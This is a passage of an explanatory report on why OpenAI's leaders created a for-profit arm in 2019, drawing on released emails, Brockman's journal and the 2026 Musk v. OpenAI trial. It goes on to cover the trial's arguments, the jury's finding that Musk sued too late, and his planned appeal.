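A public listing would make the Foundation's control harder to protect. Public shareholders would include large funds that expect directors to care about the share price, and together they could use the two-thirds vote to remove some of the directors who don't. The Foundation would keep its Class N shares unless it chose otherwise, and the PBC could not create rival voting shares without the Foundation's written approval. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that these powers, and the safety committee's contract with the PBC, will survive the listing. If bankers or investors ask the Foundation to weaken these protections, the attorneys general will get 21 days' notice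 of any material cut to the Class N rights. The decision will fall to the Foundation's board, where nine of the eleven members are also directors of the PBC, the company seeking the money.

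## What emails, diaries and the 2026 trial showed about the 2019 decision

Zico Kolter and Bret Taylor gave their evidence about safety oversight at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, held in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Most of the trial was about much earlier events. Musk accused Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of betraying the charity he had helped to found, and the case made public private records from the years before OpenAI LP. In March 2019 outsiders could only guess whether OpenAI's leaders believed their own explanation for the change, and these records allow a better guess.

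Each side released documents that suited its case. In December 2024, while fighting Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) published emails and messages from 2015 to 2022 under the title *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, with some passages blacked out. Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's journal and questioned him about it in court. The most convincing documents are those that hurt the side that released them, and OpenAI's collection includes several.

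### When OpenAI decided it needed billions

In February 2016, Ilya Sutskever told Musk that powerful ideas mattered most in building AI and that massive clusters of computers "play a less important role". By June 2017 he had changed his mind, writing that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly and that OpenAI needed ten times as many graphics chips within a month or two. He explained that researchers had recently learned to combine hundreds of chips in one experiment, so a small cluster was no longer enough to compete.

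The emails support Brockman's account to Lex Fridman that OpenAI's estimate of the cost changed around 2017. They are also a partial answer to TechCrunch's objection that computing was already expensive in 2015, since Sutskever at least had once thought it mattered less. He gave the same explanation at the trial, where he said that the question of how to get a big computer was "the genesis of the for-profit conversations" (The Ringer, 2026). The emails are better evidence than the testimony because he wrote them almost two years before OpenAI had to defend the change.

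In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that AGI would take less than $10 billion in hardware, close to the roughly $10 billion that OpenAI's directors later gave as their 2019 estimate. But for the next year he wanted only to expand the cluster from 600 chips to 5,000, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run. Donors could have paid for that. The charity received about $133.2 million in contributions between 2016 and 2020, according to OpenAI's motion asking the judge to decide the case without a trial (OpenAI, 2025).

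On 17 December 2018, twelve weeks before the March 2019 announcement, Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years "even with aggressive growth". OpenAI therefore needed investors to grow much faster, as its leaders said at the time, rather than to stay open. It could have spent longer looking for another source of money, though a laboratory that waits until its money has nearly run out has to accept whatever terms investors offer.

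Altman mentioned in the same email that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. So he had been dealing with Microsoft for at least five months when he told an audience in May 2019 that OpenAI had no plans to make revenue. He did not mention an investment or a licence in the email, so he may not have been discussing those yet.

### The alternatives they considered

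OpenAI's leaders had considered several alternatives that they did not discuss publicly in 2019. In July 2017 their talks with Musk included a possible merger with a company that designed AI chips. Later that month Brockman proposed that OpenAI remain a nonprofit until the end of the year, become a for-profit research and hardware company in 2018, and eventually turn into a government project. For the date of that last step he wrote "when: ??". They also considered an initial coin offering, the sale of a new cryptocurrency to the public. Musk refused to support it because he expected it to destroy OpenAI's credibility.

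By January 2018, Brockman had written in an email that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years. He said these people had an "appetite" for donating but a "very large appetite" for investing. He gave no amounts, so the email does not show that donations would have fallen short of what OpenAI needed. He also wrote that OpenAI was losing recruits "pretty much only" over pay, which supports the leaders' later argument that they needed to offer equity.

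In the same email, Brockman wrote that Altman had been working on a "fundraising structure". This confirms what Jack Clark's remark to TechCrunch had implied, that OpenAI's leaders were already considering investors when they published the Charter in April 2018. Brockman also described "the moral high ground" as OpenAI's biggest tool. To keep it, he wrote, OpenAI had to "try our best to remain a non-profit", because its "fiduciary duty should be to humanity". This was more than a year before Vice and TechCrunch pointed out what OpenAI stood to lose. The Charter, published three months after the email, used nearly the same words about duty but did not include the aim of remaining a nonprofit.

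### Did they believe in AGI?

The sceptics Irpan described in 2019 thought that AGI was a story OpenAI told to raise money. Sutskever also said in private that AGI might be near. In a July 2017 email to Musk, a major donor, he wrote that in as little as four years OpenAI might have enough computing power for "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm, which he thought would take another two to four years to find. He also predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, which was badly wrong. He probably meant all of it, but he was also trying to persuade Musk to give more money, which the email asked for.

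A 2018 staff meeting is better evidence, because nobody there was raising funds. Musk was explaining to the 50 or 60 employees why he was leaving the board. Joshua Achiam, then a junior researcher and now OpenAI's "chief futurist", testified that members of the safety staff asked Musk whether he would start a race to build AGI. Achiam told him such a race would be unsafe, and Musk called him a jackass. According to Local News Matters, Achiam's colleagues later gave him a trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety". Achiam was a witness friendly to OpenAI and held more than $10 million of its equity. Still, the staff would have had little reason to argue with a departing director about the dangers of AGI if they had regarded it as a fundraising story.

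### Musk's own plan for a for-profit

Musk had doubts about the nonprofit structure before OpenAI existed. In November 2015 he told Altman that an ordinary company with "a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better. According to Brockman's notes of a July 2017 meeting, Musk said that a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any longer. When OpenAI's program beat leading Dota 2 players in one-on-one matches that August, Musk called the result "the triggering event" for the next step.

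The founders spent the next six weeks negotiating a for-profit company. Shivon Zilis, who passed messages between Musk and the others, reported that Musk was fairly firm about owning 50% to 60%. OpenAI says he also insisted on being chief executive. On 15 September 2017, Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the planned company. So OpenAI's leaders knew about that legal form eight years before they adopted it, though Brockman did not mention it to Fridman in 2019.

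Musk's email of 13 September is milder than the "absolute control" OpenAI says he demanded. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew, and that he wanted about 25% of the influence over a board of 16. Brockman and Sutskever feared he would not give up control once AGI was close. This was reasonable, because his proposal depended on future directors he would have had a large part in choosing.

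The negotiations collapsed on 20 September. Musk wrote that the others should either start something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that otherwise he was "a fool" providing free funding for their start-up. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Four months later Altman was designing the fundraising structure Brockman mentioned. Musk could fairly feel that Altman's enthusiasm had been short-lived, but Brockman emailed him about the new structure at the time.

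In early 2018 Musk proposed that OpenAI join Tesla, but OpenAI's staff refused. That December, ten months after leaving OpenAI's board, he said the company had a 0% chance of mattering next to Google without a dramatic change, and advised it to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it".

These emails badly weaken the idea that Musk was shocked to find a company attached to the charity. They are much less useful for judging whether OpenAI broke its promises to the public. The founders made those promises in December 2015 to donors, recruits and readers who knew nothing of these discussions, and one founder's private doubts did not release the whole group from them.

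### Signs of personal motives

The most awkward passage for OpenAI is one it published itself. On 20 September 2017, shortly before Musk broke off the talks, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk and Altman that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions. They had not pressed Musk about control because they thought their own equity was good enough. The founders had hoped to avoid this kind of distraction by starting a nonprofit. In their defence, Brockman and Sutskever admitted the problem and offered to give up their equity, and the company they were discussing was never formed.

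The same email shows that Altman's closest colleagues shared some of the outsiders' doubts about him. They asked whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation" and said they could not understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, a title he took at OpenAI LP eighteen months later.

Brockman's journal should be the best evidence of what he thought, because he was not writing to persuade anyone. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports an entry in which he wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out. In another entry, he asked when he would ever have a chance to "truly own my destiny". The ethical problem he saw in the first entry was about his treatment of Musk, not about the public. OpenAI says it offered Musk equity in the capped company several times and he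 declined. The second entry might be about money, or about working for someone as domineering as Musk. Musk's lawyers picked these lines from a private diary, where people record passing moods as well as plans.

AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Brockman disclosed at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. That is about 3.5% of a company then valued at $852 billion. Altman had told Musk in October 2022 that he had no equity and never had. The University of Michigan's endowment, an early outside investor, had put in $20 million, and its stake had grown to $2 billion, the 100-fold return that people had thought absurd in 2019.

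Brockman's fortune is poor evidence of his motives at the time, because his returns were capped and hardly anyone expected OpenAI to become so valuable. He could also have wanted to be rich and believed that AGI would cost billions. The records are consistent with both, and they make it very hard to argue that OpenAI's leaders invented the need for capital as a cover.

| Record | Who made it public | What it supports |
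|---|---|---|
| Sutskever's emails on computing, 2016 and 2017 | OpenAI | The need for capital |
| Musk's terms for a for-profit, September 2017 | OpenAI | Musk's willingness to drop the nonprofit structure |
| Brockman and Sutskever's email on financial return, September 2017 | OpenAI | Personal gain as one influence |
| Brockman's email on "the moral high ground", January 2018 | OpenAI | The need for capital, and awareness of what the change would cost |
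| Altman's email on OpenAI's funds, December 2018 | OpenAI | A wish to grow, with no immediate shortage |
| Brockman's journal | Musk's lawyers | Personal motives, and guilt about Musk |
| Brockman's $30 billion stake | Brockman, testifying at the trial | The size of his eventual gain |

### What Musk claimed

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, nearly 30% of the contributions it reported for 2016 to 2020. He first sued in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case in June, and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August. The federal case grew to 26 claims. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed many of them, and Musk abandoned his fraud claims a few days before the trial, according to AI Law Wiki.

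Two claims against OpenAI and its leaders remained. To prove breach of charitable trust, Musk had to show that his gifts created a duty to use the money for a particular charitable purpose, and that the defendants broke that duty. To prove unjust enrichment, he had to show that they had unfairly kept a benefit at his expense. He also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach of trust.

Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that OpenAI had moved its employees and intellectual property into the for-profit company and left the charity as a "shell". He compared it to a museum whose gift shop takes over the building and sells the Picassos. An expert for Musk attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times what he gave. Shortly before the trial, Musk said that any money awarded should go to OpenAI's charity, not to him. He also wanted the court to remove Altman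 and Brockman and undo the for-profit structure.

### How OpenAI defended itself

OpenAI denied that anyone had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. One of its lawyers, Sarah Eddy, told the jury that Musk had donated without conditions and so had no charitable trust to enforce, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). An accountant testifying for OpenAI said it had spent all of his donations on its mission.

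In its 2025 motion, OpenAI had also argued that Musk was not legally the donor. He had given through charitable funds at Vanguard and Fidelity and through Y Combinator's charity, all of which took control of the money before passing it on. In return he got an immediate tax deduction. In January 2026 the judge refused to end the case on this or any other ground and sent it to trial, as MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026) reported.

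The motion also describes a little-noticed amendment to OpenAI's certificate of incorporation in April 2020, two months before the company began selling access to GPT-3. The charity had promised to seek to "open source" its technology when applicable. The amendment changed this to "distribute", which fits a paid service much better.

Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer testifying for OpenAI, told the jury that 92 of the 100 largest American charities had for-profit subsidiaries. He said a subsidiary could be larger than its parent, as with the trust that runs a school in Pennsylvania and owns the Hershey chocolate company. These examples show that OpenAI's legal form was ordinary, but they do not address Molo's complaint, because the Hershey trust still runs its school, whereas OpenAI moved nearly all its research into the company. David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, testified that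 OpenAI's practices departed from nonprofit custom. A Harvard law professor called by OpenAI told the jury that Schizer was repeatedly wrong.

### Why the 2019 announcement mattered to the deadline

A statute of limitations sets a deadline for suing. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, and OpenAI argued that he had only two years for one version of the unjust enrichment claim. He filed in federal court on 5 August 2024, so he was too late if he knew, or reasonably should have known, about the conduct he complained of by 5 August 2021.

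OpenAI announced the capped-profit company on its website in March 2019, more than five years before Musk's federal lawsuit. Musk knew even earlier, because Altman had sent him a draft. The only change Musk requested was a clear statement that he had "no financial interest in the for-profit arm". Microsoft's $1 billion investment was public that July, and in September 2020 Musk tweeted that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Within days of the 2019 announcement, journalists had also published the main argument of his lawsuit, that OpenAI had abandoned its founding promise, which later made it harder for anyone to say they had not noticed.

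Musk answered that he had realised what was happening in three phases, the last beginning around 2022. Daily Journal summarises his case as saying that the breach was not complete, or that he was not aware of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the caps on profits. But the documents Fortune saw in 2023 capped Microsoft's profits at $92 billion, which contradicts his claim about the caps. OpenAI removed them in October 2025, after he had sued.

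A better argument available to him was that a donor might accept a company that served the charity and object only when it became, in his words, "the main thing". A deadline for suing is a problem when change is gradual, as the critics Irpan described had feared it would be, because a donor may not have enough proof until the deadline has passed. But OpenAI LP employed nearly all of OpenAI's researchers from its first day, so the company was arguably already the main thing in 2019.

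### The verdict

On the morning of 18 May 2026, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously decided that Musk had sued too late. The jury's verdict was advisory, so the judge could have ignored it, but she adopted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding".

The first question on the verdict form was about timing, and the jurors did not go on to the others. According to a New York Times report cited in Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), they found that Musk had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021. They did not explain which emails, tweets or announcements had persuaded them.

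The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether anyone had breached that trust, or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves unfairly. The attorneys general did not answer those questions either when they agreed, with conditions, to the 2025 recapitalisation.

Both sides claimed more than the jury had found. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision "substantive" and said the jurors had found Musk's stories to be "just that: stories, not facts". The jurors had rejected Musk's account of when he knew, but they had not ruled on the rest. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". The Decoder reported that he also wrote that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves "by stealing a charity". No court has found that they did. Molo was more accurate, noting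 that there was no finding on breach of charitable trust, although he thought his evidence on it was strong.

### The appeal

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, because the ruling set "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The appeal will be difficult to win because appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's finding of fact, and the judge stressed that when Musk should have known was a factual question, as Goldman (2026) reported for Fortune in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor at Syracuse University, also thought such appeals were very rare, because a deadline is "usually a clear rule".

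On 26 May 2026, Musk's lawyers were preparing for the appeal and for a possible second phase of the case on his antitrust claims, which the jury had not considered (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*). It is unclear whether they have since filed the appeal. Even if Musk won it, the appeals court could rule only that he had sued in time, leaving another trial to decide whether anyone broke a charitable trust.
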